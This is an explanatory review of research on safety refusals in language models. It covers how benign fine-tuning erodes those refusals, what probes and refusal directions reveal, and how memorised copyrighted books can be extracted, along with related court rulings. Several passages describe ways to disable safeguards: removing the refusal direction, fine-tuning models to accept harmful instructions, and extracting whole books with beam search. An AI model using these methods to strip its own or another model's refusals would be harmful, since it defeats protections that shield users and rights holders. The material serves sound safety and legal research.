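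The model could evidently still refuse. Fine-tuning had tied the new behaviour largely to the wording used in training, as one would expect if the model infers the task from the prompt. Using the safety prompt in training as well weakened the effect. A model trained and tested with that prompt went from 0% to 18.1%, perhaps because it had learned to associate the prompt with answering maths problems.

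### The same examples with different weights

Heimann and Jacob kept the training examples fixed and changed only how much each token counted. Ordinary fine-tuning averages the loss over all tokens. In GSM8K, the worked reasoning is long and the final answer short, so the answer makes up only 5.09% of the tokens and receives 5.09% of the weight. Their alternative averages each part separately and then gives the two averages equal weight:

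$$L_{\text{ordinary}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\ell_t,\qquad L_{\text{balanced}}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_R}\sum_{t\in R}\ell_t+\frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{t\in A}\ell_t\right)$$

Here ℓ_t is the loss on token t, N is the total number of tokens, R and A are the sets of reasoning and answer tokens, and n_R and n_A are the numbers of tokens in each. Each answer token counts about 9.8 times as much as before.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on 2,000 math problems from GSM8K. They then gave it 420 harmful prompts and 350 harmless ones, some of which sound dangerous, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

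| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Refusals of harmful prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 95.5% | 19.8% | 58.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.0% | 7.3% | 68.4% |
| Equal weight for reasoning and answer | 85.7% | 10.2% | 67.4% |
| Still more weight on the answer | 89.2% | 11.3% | 64.8% |

Equal weighting preserved about a third of the refusals that ordinary fine-tuning lost. The improvement appeared with all five seeds, and a paired test gave a p-value of about 0.036, which is moderate evidence. Maths accuracy barely fell, so the model had not kept its refusals simply by learning less. The result shows that the amount of damage depends on more than the choice of examples.

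Ordinary fine-tuning made the model refuse both harmful and harmless prompts less often. The log-odds of refusal, calculated from the overall rates, fell by about 1.6 for harmful prompts and 1.1 for harmless ones. Comparing the two suggests that much of the damage is a general drop in the tendency to refuse, with a smaller loss in the ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

Heimann and Jacob argue that their method makes the model better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, because the gap between the two refusal rates widens from 73.7 to 75.5 percentage points. But the gap can also widen when a model becomes more likely to refuse prompts of both kinds. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, equal weighting raised the log-odds of refusal by 0.34 for harmful prompts and 0.37 for harmless ones, which is nearly the same shift. The last row of the table supports their claim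 better, with rises of 0.66 for harmful prompts and 0.48 for harmless ones, though maths accuracy fell by 3.6 points.

The method is also suited only to data in which a short answer sits inside a long text. Heimann and Jacob do not expect it to help with Alpaca, where the answer makes up most of the response.

### Adding refusals to the training data

If refusals weaken because the new data contain none, adding some should reduce the damage. Qi and colleagues added safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals, to Alpaca before training GPT-3.5 Turbo on it. Harmful compliance was 31.8% without safety examples, 21.8% with 250, 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000. The missing refusals therefore explain part of the damage, but even with 1,000 examples the rate was still far above the original model's 5.5%.

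Safety examples added to the training data can work better when they match its style. Eiras and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a version of PIQA that they had rewritten to encourage obedience, and harmful compliance rose to 56%. Mixing in 10% ordinary safety examples lowered the rate to 23.9%. When they first paraphrased the safety examples to match the style of the training data, the rate fell to zero.

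Adding safety data can also backfire. Zhang and colleagues added one safety example for every 100 task examples, using two public collections, Aegis and BeaverTails. The figures below show harmful compliance after fine-tuning, averaged over seven tasks and three sets of harmful requests.

| Added to the task data | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
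| Random examples from Aegis | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Random examples from BeaverTails | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| BeaverTails refusals, balanced across harm categories | 27.9% | 22.7% | 71.7% |
| BeaverTails refusals selected by DataRx | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise to noisy examples in BeaverTails. Their method, DataRx, picks the refusals that differ most from what the model would have said. It also chooses only from examples in which the reply really is a refusal, so its advantage over random selection comes partly from excluding bad examples. The comparison with the category-balanced refusals is fairer, and DataRx still did better in all three models. The balanced refusals left Llama and Qwen slightly worse off than no safety data, which is hard to explain if the filter worked as intended.

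A simpler experiment in the same work avoids most of these complications. The researchers split harmful requests from Aegis into those a model already refused and those it answered, then paired every request with the same one-sentence refusal. For all three models, training on the requests the model had answered gave better protection. Since the refusal text was identical, the benefit must have come from the choice of requests.

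### Protection for categories outside the mix

No safety dataset covers every kind of harm, so the value of safety training depends on how far its protection spreads beyond the training examples. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) reports that safety training made LLaVA, a model that takes both images and text, behave safely even on categories of harm that the researchers had left out of the training data. But text-only safety examples were not enough to protect it, which suggests that the protection spread more easily between categories of harm than between formats.

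The GSM8K experiments had a similar result. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* reports that adding 2,483 safety examples brought harmful compliance close to zero on AdvBench and DirectHarm4, whose requests resemble those examples in style. The model could still comply with the harmful requests in GSM-Danger, which are written in a different style. A tester who used only requests resembling the safety examples would have missed this.

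In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) found a case where safety training did not reliably carry over to a new subject. They trained models on 1,000 examples of advice that is sound in its own setting, such as sharing research data. The models then gave similar advice where it would violate people's privacy. Adding as many as 4,000 general safety examples, from a collection spanning 19 categories of harm, did not reliably prevent this, but adding good answers about the affected subject did.

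These results are compatible because they involve different kinds of failure. Practice at refusing crimes teaches a model little about giving careful advice on how an app should handle its users' data, but practice at refusing other categories of request may well help it refuse requests for malware. A cleaner test for text models would leave malware out of the safety examples, fine-tune on Alpaca, and count only refusals of malware requests.

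### What a count of refusals leaves open

Qi and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning on benign data might weaken refusals because the model forgets its safety training or because practice at being helpful makes it less cautious. Their counts are consistent with both explanations.

A count of harmful answers also depends on both a model's willingness to answer and its ability. When Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca for longer, harmful compliance fell from 31.8% after one pass through the data to 27.3% after three and 23% after five. The researchers thought this was probably because overtraining had made the model worse at answering requests in general, not because its safeguard had recovered.

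These experiments also provide no evidence about memorised text, because copyright is not among the 11 categories. A model that refused all 330 requests might still continue a memorised novel from its opening page.

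## Measurements inside models whose refusals weakened

A fine-tuned model that still recognises harmful requests only needs to start refusing them again, but one that no longer recognises them must relearn which requests are harmful. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by counting refusals, so they measure what the model computes before it replies.

### Reading and changing a model's states

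As a model processes text, each layer of the network produces a list of several thousand numbers for every token. This list is the hidden state, and the next layer works from it. To build a probe for harmfulness, a researcher runs several hundred harmful and harmless requests through the model and records the hidden state h at one layer and one token position. A standard fitting procedure then finds weights w and a constant b that make the score

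$$s(h)=w\cdot h+b$$

positive for harmful requests and negative for harmless ones. Finally, the researcher tries the probe on new requests. A weighted sum is too simple to work out by itself whether a request is harmful. If the probe succeeds, the states must already distinguish harmful requests, or at least something that tends to accompany harm, such as a style of writing.

The usual measure of success is AUROC, the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC barely changes once the two groups hardly overlap, so researchers also measure the distance between the groups, in units of the typical spread σ within each:

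$$d'=\frac{\bar s_{\text{harmful}}-\bar s_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma}$$

If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, halving d′ from 6 to 3 lowers AUROC only from about 0.99999 to 0.983.

To study fine-tuning, a researcher can freeze the probe by fitting w and b on the aligned model and using the same values on the fine-tuned one. The frozen probe succeeds only if harmfulness is still readable in the old way, whereas a newly fitted probe might also succeed if the fine-tuned model encodes harmfulness in a new way.

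A refusal direction needs no fitting. The researcher averages the states for harmful requests that the model refuses, averages those for harmless requests that it answers, and subtracts the second average from the first to get a direction r. Researchers can then change a state while the model is running, either by adding the direction or by removing whatever part of the state lies along it:

$$h\rightarrow h+\alpha r\qquad\text{or}\qquad h\rightarrow h-(h\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r$$

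Here α sets the strength of the push and r̂ is r scaled to length 1. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did both in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Removing the direction from chat models largely disabled their refusals of 100 harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Unlike a probe alone, these interventions show that changing the state changes what the model does.

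### The end of the request and the start of the answer

Chat software adds a fixed template around the user's request before passing it to the model. The template's closing tokens mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's. The model has processed the whole request by the request's last token, but it computes the first token of its answer at the template's last token.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that the states at these two positions group requests differently. When a model answered a harmful request, its state at the request's last token still resembled the states for other harmful requests, but its state at the template's last token resembled the states for requests the model accepts. Zhao and colleagues also found that models refused far fewer harmful requests without the closing template tokens.

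In Llama 2, the cosine of the angle between the refusal direction and a harmfulness direction computed at the request's last token was only around 0.1. The cosine is 1 if two directions coincide and 0 if they are at right angles.

Adding either direction can make a model refuse, so the researchers designed a test to tell them apart. They told the model that a user wanted to do something harmless, such as make a cake, and asked whether this could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly". A push towards refusing would hardly explain this change, since a compliant reply might also begin with "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", but this is weaker evidence that the model's judgment stayed the same, because "No" is also a way to refuse. In the researchers' example about making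 a bomb, adding the refusal direction also produced "No".

Zhao and colleagues then trained models to accept harmful instructions and found that this had little effect on the harmfulness signal. But this was a deliberate attack, and most customers fine-tune on harmless data.

### 138 models fine-tuned on harmless data

Cao and colleagues used frozen probes at both positions to study benign fine-tuning. They took eight aligned models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Ministral and OLMo, and trained each separately on five datasets with LoRA. Each run used 1,600 examples, and they ran each pairing of model and dataset with three random seeds. They also trained all the weights of two models on three of the datasets, which brought the total to 138 fine-tuned models.

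The harmful requests came from AdvBench and HarmBench, another public collection. The researchers fitted the probes on 864 requests, half of them harmful, and kept 576 for testing. They counted refusals as weakened if harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points, which happened in 84 of the 138 models. The table covers the LoRA runs on seven of the eight models.

| Training data | Runs with weakened refusals | Rise in harmful compliance |
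|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 21 of 21 | median 22 points |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 18 of 21 | median 22 points |
| Code-Alpaca (programming instructions) | 15 of 21 | median 15 points |
| GSM8K (maths problems) | 3 of 21 | 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B, at most a few in the others |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 0 of 21 | at most a few points |

The eighth model, which activates only part of its network for each token, was affected less. Full training weakened refusals in all 18 runs. Across the three random seeds for a given model and dataset, the highest and lowest results typically differed by 5 points, and in one case by 26.

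The frozen probe distinguished harmful from harmless requests at the request's last token in every fine-tuned model, with an AUROC of at least 0.9987, even in a version of Ministral that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests. The separation d′ at the template's last token fell to a median of 0.38 times its original size in models whose refusals had weakened, compared with 0.87 times in models whose refusals had held. The next table gives this ratio for several probes, where 1 means fine-tuning left the separation unchanged.

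| Probe | Request's last token, refusals weakened | Request's last token, refusals held | Template's last token, refusals weakened | Template's last token, refusals held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, frozen | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Harmfulness, fitted again after fine-tuning | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Harmfulness, frozen, requests from other sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
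| Length of the request, frozen | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

At the template's last token, harmful requests moved towards the harmless side, while harmless requests stayed where they were. On a scale where 0 is the aligned model's average score for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones, the question about robbing a bank started at 1.02 in Llama-3.1-8B. After training on Alpaca, it scored 0.52 and the model explained how to do it. After training on GSM8K instead, it scored 1.01 and the model refused.

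Models whose harmful compliance rose more kept less separation at this token, with a rank correlation of −0.87 across all 138 models. Within each of the eight models, every version with weakened refusals had less separation left than every version whose refusals held. But the levels aren't comparable across models. Some versions of Gemma kept only 0.42 to 0.50 of the separation even though their harmful compliance rose by at most 8 points, while versions of Qwen3-32B with weakened refusals kept 0.57 to 0.76. A developer could use the measurement to rank fine-tuned versions of one model, but not to set a single pass mark for all models.

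Some of this correlation is expected. The first word of the reply depends directly on the state at the template's last token, so a model that has switched from refusing to answering must have a different state there. Fine-tuning also trains the model on how answers begin, which could change that state whether or not refusals weaken. To measure this general effect, the researchers built a probe for whether a request is longer than average, a property unrelated to harm. The probe's separation at the template's last token fell in every fine-tuned model, so part of the change is general. But where refusals had weakened, it fell less than the separation for harmfulness, and in only two of the eight models was it lower in every weakened version than in all the others.

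Refitting the probe after fine-tuning recovered some of the lost separation, raising the median from 0.38 to 0.67. Part of the loss therefore comes from the model encoding the same information differently.

The internal change also came early. In the runs that ended with weakened refusals, the separation at the template's last token had fallen to 0.50 after 25 of the 200 steps, close to its final 0.45. Harmful compliance had by then risen less than half as much as it eventually would, as one would expect if refusals start out very probable.

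Cao and colleagues also compared individual requests within each model. The harmful requests that a fine-tuned model answered had moved furthest towards the harmless side, to a median score of 0.39, against 0.62 for those it still refused. The aligned model's scores did not predict well which requests the fine-tuned model would answer. This counts somewhat against the idea that fine-tuning weakens every refusal by the same amount, because the most borderline requests should then have got through first. However, a probe's score is an imperfect measure of how firmly a model refuses. Scores were also only loosely linked to behaviour. The score for a request about growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria fell from 0.97 to 0.30, yet the model still advised against it.

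### What an intact reading means

Cao and colleagues use "decodable" to mean only that a linear probe fitted on the aligned model can still separate the requests. They make no causal claim about either position, so the change at the template's last token may cause the weaker refusals or merely accompany them.

A probe that still separates harmful from harmless prompts after fine-tuning also doesn't show that any safety training survives. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested three base models that had never had assistant training. Probes separated the prompts almost as well in these models (AUROC 0.907 to 0.944) as in the aligned versions (0.946 to 0.976). Fine-tuning could therefore erase everything that assistant training added and still leave most of this distinction in place.

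The near-perfect scores may be partly due to style, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections and a probe could score higher by detecting differences in how they were written. When Cao and colleagues used collections that the probes had never seen, AUROC at the request's last token was 0.83 to 0.96 even before fine-tuning, and 0.67 to 0.93 when the harmless requests were written to look harmful. In models whose refusals had weakened, the separation at the request fell to 84% of its original size on the new collections, still a much smaller loss than at the template's last token.

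Latent Guard, a monitor built by Zhao and colleagues, uses a model's own harmfulness signal to detect unsafe requests. On Qwen2 it detected 75% of harmful requests phrased persuasively, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. Cao and colleagues suggest that a monitor set up on the aligned model will keep working after benign fine-tuning. But at its original threshold, their probe at the request's last token flagged only 27% to 51% of harmful requests from new sources, even in the aligned models. A provider would need to calibrate such a monitor on a much wider range of requests.

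These results make it unlikely that refusals weakened in the tested models mainly because the models could no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Guo and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples damaged refusals far more than two other abilities the models had acquired. This fits their view that the step from recognising harm to refusing is the fragile part.

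### Refusals on different grounds

The 2024 result suggested that one direction might control every refusal. If so, damage to one kind would probably spread to the others. But the direction came from harmful requests, and models also refuse for other reasons. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 types of refusal in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Six types concern safety or content policy, including hate speech and help with crimes. Two concern things a language model can't do, and two concern questions that are incomplete or have no definite answer. The last type is the mistaken refusal of harmless requests.

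In Gemma, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. It was 0.92 for crime and hate speech, and 0.40 for crime and incomplete questions. Recomputing a direction from different prompts of the same type gave cosines of about 0.95 or more, so the choice of prompts doesn't explain the differences.

A cosine of 0.5 between two refusal directions is weak evidence that the refusals have anything in common, because ten of the 11 directions start from the same pool of harmless prompts. If the average states for two types of refusal and for the harmless prompts are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The directions from the harmless prompts to the two types then meet at 60 degrees, which gives a cosine of 0.5.

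Interventions are more informative. Joad and colleagues found that adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. In Gemma, adding enough of any one direction made the model refuse about 90% or more of both harmful and harmless prompts. The style of refusal differed between directions. With the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, it refused to help steal money from an old lady partly on the ground that it was not a person. They conclude that the directions act like a single control for whether a model refuses.

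But a push strong enough to make a model refuse nearly everything can hide differences between directions. With a more moderate push, the direction for crime made Gemma refuse every harmless prompt, while the direction for incomplete questions made it refuse only 47% of them.

Removing a direction separates the types more clearly. The researchers took prompts that Gemma normally refused and removed a direction derived from safety prompts. Gemma then refused none of the prompts about crime, hate speech or other inappropriate topics, but it still refused 34% to 45% of the prompts in each of the four types that concern missing abilities or unclear questions. The researchers put the remaining refusal rate for these four types at roughly 30% to 50% across the three models, though for incomplete questions it was only 11% in Llama and 15% in Qwen.

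The result depends heavily on which prompts define the direction. A direction computed from a mixture of all 11 types removed more refusals than most directions computed from a single type, as expected if refusals share a component. Over five random selections of prompts, the mixed direction removed an average of 35% of refusals in Qwen, 38% in Llama and 46% in Gemma. The main results of 70% to 87% come from the most successful sets of prompts, one of which was drawn from a single dataset.

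Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, avoid the problem of a shared baseline by giving each type of refusal its own matched control. They wrote 213 sets of four similar prompts. In each set, the model should decline two prompts, one because it can't know the answer and the other for safety reasons, and each has a control that the model should answer. For example, the first might ask for the phone number of a person who doesn't exist, and the second for the number of a real private person.

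Across six models, the directions for safety refusals and knowledge refusals had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. A probe trained on safety refusals classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge cases correctly, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals classified only 58% to 63% of the safety cases correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues infer that the decision to refuse forms first and the reason for refusing is determined in later layers. The unequal transfer suggests that results for one type of refusal may not hold for another, even when the two have similar directions.

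Models also recognize harm partly in ways that differ by subject. In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) computed a harmfulness direction for each of the 11 categories that Qi and colleagues used in 2023. They subtracted the part that all categories share and added the remainder to the model's internal states for harmless prompts. In Qwen, the remainder for hate and harassment increased the share of harmless prompts that the model judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points, but the model refused only 1.0% of the prompts. The remainder for illegal activity increased harmful judgments by just 5.1 points, but the model refused 7.1% of the prompts. The link between judging a request harmful and refusing it may therefore be stronger for some subjects than for others.

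### Requests for copyrighted text

None of these experiments treats requests for copyrighted text as a separate type. Cao and colleagues report no separate result for them, Joad and colleagues do not include them among the 11 types they compare, and Son and colleagues compare only knowledge and safety as grounds for refusing. Park and colleagues come closest, with intellectual-property theft as one of five subcategories of economic harm. But helping someone steal intellectual property is a different task from reciting a novel, and they report no separate result for this subcategory, which supplies 20 of the category's 100 prompt pairs.

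Fine-tuning that weakens safety refusals may also weaken copyright refusals, if both use the same signals. *SHIELD* (2024), a test of copyright compliance, identifies refusals by phrases such as "I apologize" and "I cannot comply", much like those researchers use to detect safety refusals. Zhao and colleagues observed that refusal directions vary less between categories of risk than harmfulness directions do. They suggest that fine-tuning may act mainly on these shared, superficial signals, which could explain why damage in one area spreads to others.

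Similar wording doesn't show that two refusals share a mechanism, though. A model can decline to supply a chapter because the text is under copyright, or because it says it doesn't have the text, which is closer to a knowledge refusal. If it writes a new scene instead, it may not be using a refusal direction. The results for harmfulness also don't show that a model distinguishes a novel under copyright from one that is out of copyright, since neither request is dangerous.

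Whether these measurements extend to copyright refusals is therefore untested. To find out, researchers could pair requests for chapters of recent novels with requests for chapters of novels out of copyright, using only books that the model has memorised. They could compute a copyright direction from the difference and compare it with the safety direction. They could then remove the safety direction and see whether the model starts to recite the recent novels.

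## What released models have memorised, and what stops them reciting it

Testing a copyright safeguard requires a book that the model has memorised. Nobody knows how to locate a particular text in a model's weights, so researchers give the model a passage from a book and measure how much probability it assigns to the words that come next.

### The arithmetic of recitation

Researchers usually take 100 consecutive tokens from a book and use the first 50 as the prompt and the other 50 as the target. With an open-weight model, they can run the whole passage through the network once, without generating any text, and read off the probability of each target token given the true text before it. Multiplying these 50 probabilities gives the probability that the model would continue the prompt with exactly the target text.

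Two models that both predict a book well can differ enormously on this measure. Suppose one gives each correct token a probability of 0.97 and the other gives it 0.80:

$$0.97^{50}\approx 0.22,\qquad 0.80^{50}\approx 0.000014$$

The first model would recite the passage about once in five attempts, and the second about once in 70,000. A 300-word page is about 400 tokens, so even the first model would recite it only once in roughly 200,000 attempts. To recite the page half the time, a model would need to give the correct token an average probability of about 0.998.

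One improbable token can also make an otherwise likely passage improbable. If 49 tokens in a 50-token passage each have a probability of 99% and one has a probability of 1%, the whole passage has a probability of about 0.6%, compared with about 60% if all 50 were at 99%. Exact matching is therefore a strict test, which a model can fail by changing a comma. The law professor Mark Lemley and the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper point out in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) that many failed attempts at exact recitation are near-verbatim copies.

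The 50-token minimum guards against the opposite mistake of counting good guesses as memory. Cooper and colleagues measured how often this happens with OLMo 2, a model whose training data are public. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated before the end of its training data and 5,000 from later entries. When the target was 10 tokens long, the model reproduced 7.54% of the earlier passages and about 1.84% of the later ones, so guessing could account for roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and about 0.04%, and the one later passage that the model reproduced turned out to have been in its training data.

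### Two hundred books and 14 models

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* applies this procedure to 200 books and 14 models. The books come from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated ebooks that several developers, including Meta, used for training. The researchers picked half the books at random and chose the rest to include bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

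They moved the 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time, which gives about 27,000 tests for *The Great Gatsby* alone. A target counted as extractable if its probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 0.87 per token. To check this threshold, they ran the same tests on books published after the models' training data ended. In one 2025 novel, no passage reached a trillionth of the threshold, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations.

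Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books, but some had memorised large parts of certain books. The table gives the share of each book in passages that a model would reproduce in at least 1%, 10% or 50% of attempts. All three models were trained on both books.

| Model | Book | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
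| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Larger models generally memorised more than smaller ones, and newer Llama models more than older ones of similar size. Size explains only part of the difference. At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, while DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models of about the same size had memorised 4% and 6%.

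Averages hide how much memorisation varies between books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised essentially all of George Orwell's *1984*, but only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3. A defendant could cite the lower figure to argue that memorisation is rare.

The length of the prompt also affects how much text can be extracted, so tests that use only short prompts can understate how much a model has memorised. About 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

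Repetition in the training data makes memorisation more likely, which helps to explain why models are especially likely to memorise popular books and famous lines. Seven large models from four developers had memorised the same two stretches of *Beloved*, which contain lines quoted widely online. Microsoft's Phi 4, whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books, still completed passages from the Bible and a speech by Barack Obama that appear in Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. A model can therefore recite parts of a book that its developer left out of training.

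### From passages to a whole book

High scores on separate 50-token passages don't show that a model can recite a book from beginning to end, because each test starts with the correct text. The researchers therefore gave Llama 3.1 70B only the opening of *Harry Potter*, "Mr. and Mrs. D", and let it continue from its own output. They used beam search, which tracks several likely continuations at once and looks for the most probable one overall. When the model stopped generating at the end of a chapter, their program supplied the next chapter heading.

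The result was a copy of the 304-page book with a similarity score of 99.2%. Most of the differences were in formatting or were American spellings where the reference copy had British ones. Beam search involves no randomness, so repeating the run with the same settings should produce the same text. Lemley and Cooper report that the same program, given only the first sentence of *1984*, produced hundreds of pages of that novel almost word for word. When they gave it the opening of *Sandman Slim*, the model wrote a different story but supplied the name of the book's hero.

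A model can also hold text that no one could realistically extract by sampling. Cooper and colleagues replaced the fixed 0.1% threshold with one set by the best score on a later book by the same author, after removing quotations that the model could have seen. By that standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book would come out word for word within 100,000 attempts at each passage. At the strictest threshold they calculated for any book, 10⁻²¹, a passage would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of appearing. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

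Fine-tuning could make the most difference to text in this condition. If further training on other books raised a passage's typical token probability from 0.80 to 0.97, the whole passage would become about 15,000 times as probable, even though the new examples never contained it.

The book measurements come from models that continue text, not from chat assistants. They show what a model's weights can contain before assistant training, but not how often a customer would see that text.

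### What keeps the text from coming out

Developers can act at several points between collecting the training data and showing an answer to a user.

Deduplication removes repeated text from the data before training, which reduces how much the model memorises in its weights but doesn't prevent all of it. A developer can delete extra copies of a novel and still leave its famous passages in reviews, essays and collections of quotations. Lemley and Cooper doubt that developers can eliminate memorisation entirely, and warn that trying to might damage a model in other ways.

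Assistant training also changes the weights, and a developer can include examples of the model declining to supply a protected text or offering a summary instead. Cooper notes that models trained as chatbots seldom emit training data under the standard extraction procedure, which relies on a model's tendency to continue the text it is given.

System prompts and output filters do not change a model's weights. Google's Gemini service, for instance, can cut off a response and give recitation as the reason. A filter can only detect works it has some record of. One that looks for long exact matches may also miss a copy with small changes in spelling and punctuation, such as the copy of *Harry Potter* that Llama produced.

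| Measure | What it acts on | Memorised text in the weights | What later fine-tuning can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduplication | Training data, and through them the weights | Less of it forms | Cannot recover text the model never stored |
| Training to decline or paraphrase | Weights | Can remain | Can weaken the restriction |
| System prompt | Instructions given with each request | Remains | Can weaken obedience to it |
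| Output filter | Text on its way to the user | Remains | Leaves the filter unchanged |

Lemley and Cooper report that researchers have shown production chat models retain copyrighted text they don't normally output. The safeguard for those works is to suppress the text, so its strength depends on the measures in the last three rows.

### Why courts care where the text is

Copyright law gives authors control over reproduction, which raises two separate questions about a language model. One is whether its output reproduces a book, and the other is whether its weights are already a reproduction, even if nobody sees the output.

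On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a suit over nine song lyrics brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters. The court found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics in reproducible form. According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the judges considered it irrelevant that the model stores the lyrics as probability values, since they can be retrieved. They also held that the exception for text and data mining, which permits copying for analysis, did not cover copies that remain in a finished model. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany.

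The Munich Regional Court held OpenAI, not the user who typed the prompt, responsible for the output. According to The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*, the judges reasoned that the company chose the training data, trained the model and controlled what it memorised. They accepted that removing text from a trained model is difficult but still required OpenAI to prevent further infringement. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI) on copyright* suggests that providers might comply through filters, internal rules on outputs, licences or retraining. However, filters and rules would deal only with the output, and under the court's reasoning the copy in the weights is also an infringement.

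OpenAI appealed that judgment in early December 2025, according to MME (2026), and the case summary lists the appeal as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court. The dispute could go on to the Court of Justice of the European Union. That court already had a Hungarian case before it, C-250/25, when the European Audiovisual Observatory described the Munich ruling, and the Hungarian case was expected to clarify some of the same points of EU law.

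The Munich court extended its reasoning to music on 31 July 2026, when GEMA won a case against Suno, whose model generates songs. The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA* reports that the judgment bars Suno from producing close imitations of six well-known German songs. The judges again treated memorisation in the model as reproduction. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that they compared the model's memorisation to JPEG and MP3 files, which also store a work imperfectly. Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026) reports that Suno must also pay damages.

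The English High Court reached the opposite result in November 2025, holding in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. The two courts applied different laws, and they also had different evidence, because the Munich judges had lyrics that the model could reproduce. The judgments conflict on how to treat weights in general, but an English court might still accept a claim about a novel that a model reproduces in full.

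When Lemley and Cooper published their article in 2026, no American court had decided whether a model's weights contain a copy of the works it was trained on. Judges had rejected the broader claim that a model infringes simply because its developer trained it on protected works. Much of the American litigation concerns fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge found that Meta's training was fair use on the evidence presented. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), an expert could not get any Llama model to produce more than fifty words and punctuation marks from the plaintiffs' books, and the court concluded that nobody could use Llama to read the books.

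The book study found, however, that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised much of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, whose author was among the plaintiffs. Both findings can be right, because a model can store a large part of a book in pieces without being a usable substitute for it. The study tested passages of about 37 words, prompting the model with text from the book each time, while the judge considered whether Llama could replace the books for readers.

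### How easily must the text come out?

Cooper and Grimmelmann argued in an earlier article, which The Laboratorium (2024) summarises, that a model that has memorised training data is a copy of those data in the sense used by copyright law. Lemley and Cooper now expect courts in the United States to adopt a narrower rule, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if someone can extract the work with relatively little effort. Lemley has represented defendants in several AI copyright cases, including Meta, though he had no clients at the time of publication.

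They begin by comparing Llama 3.1 70B with Microsoft Word. Word contains every letter needed for *Hamlet*, but a user has to type the play to get it out, so it would be meaningless to say that Word contains *Hamlet*. Llama 3.1 70B needs only the first few words of *Harry Potter* to produce the rest, so the text must have come from the model, and they think a court would probably find a copy there. By the same reasoning, the model would not count as containing *Sandman Slim*, at least until someone finds a better way to extract it.

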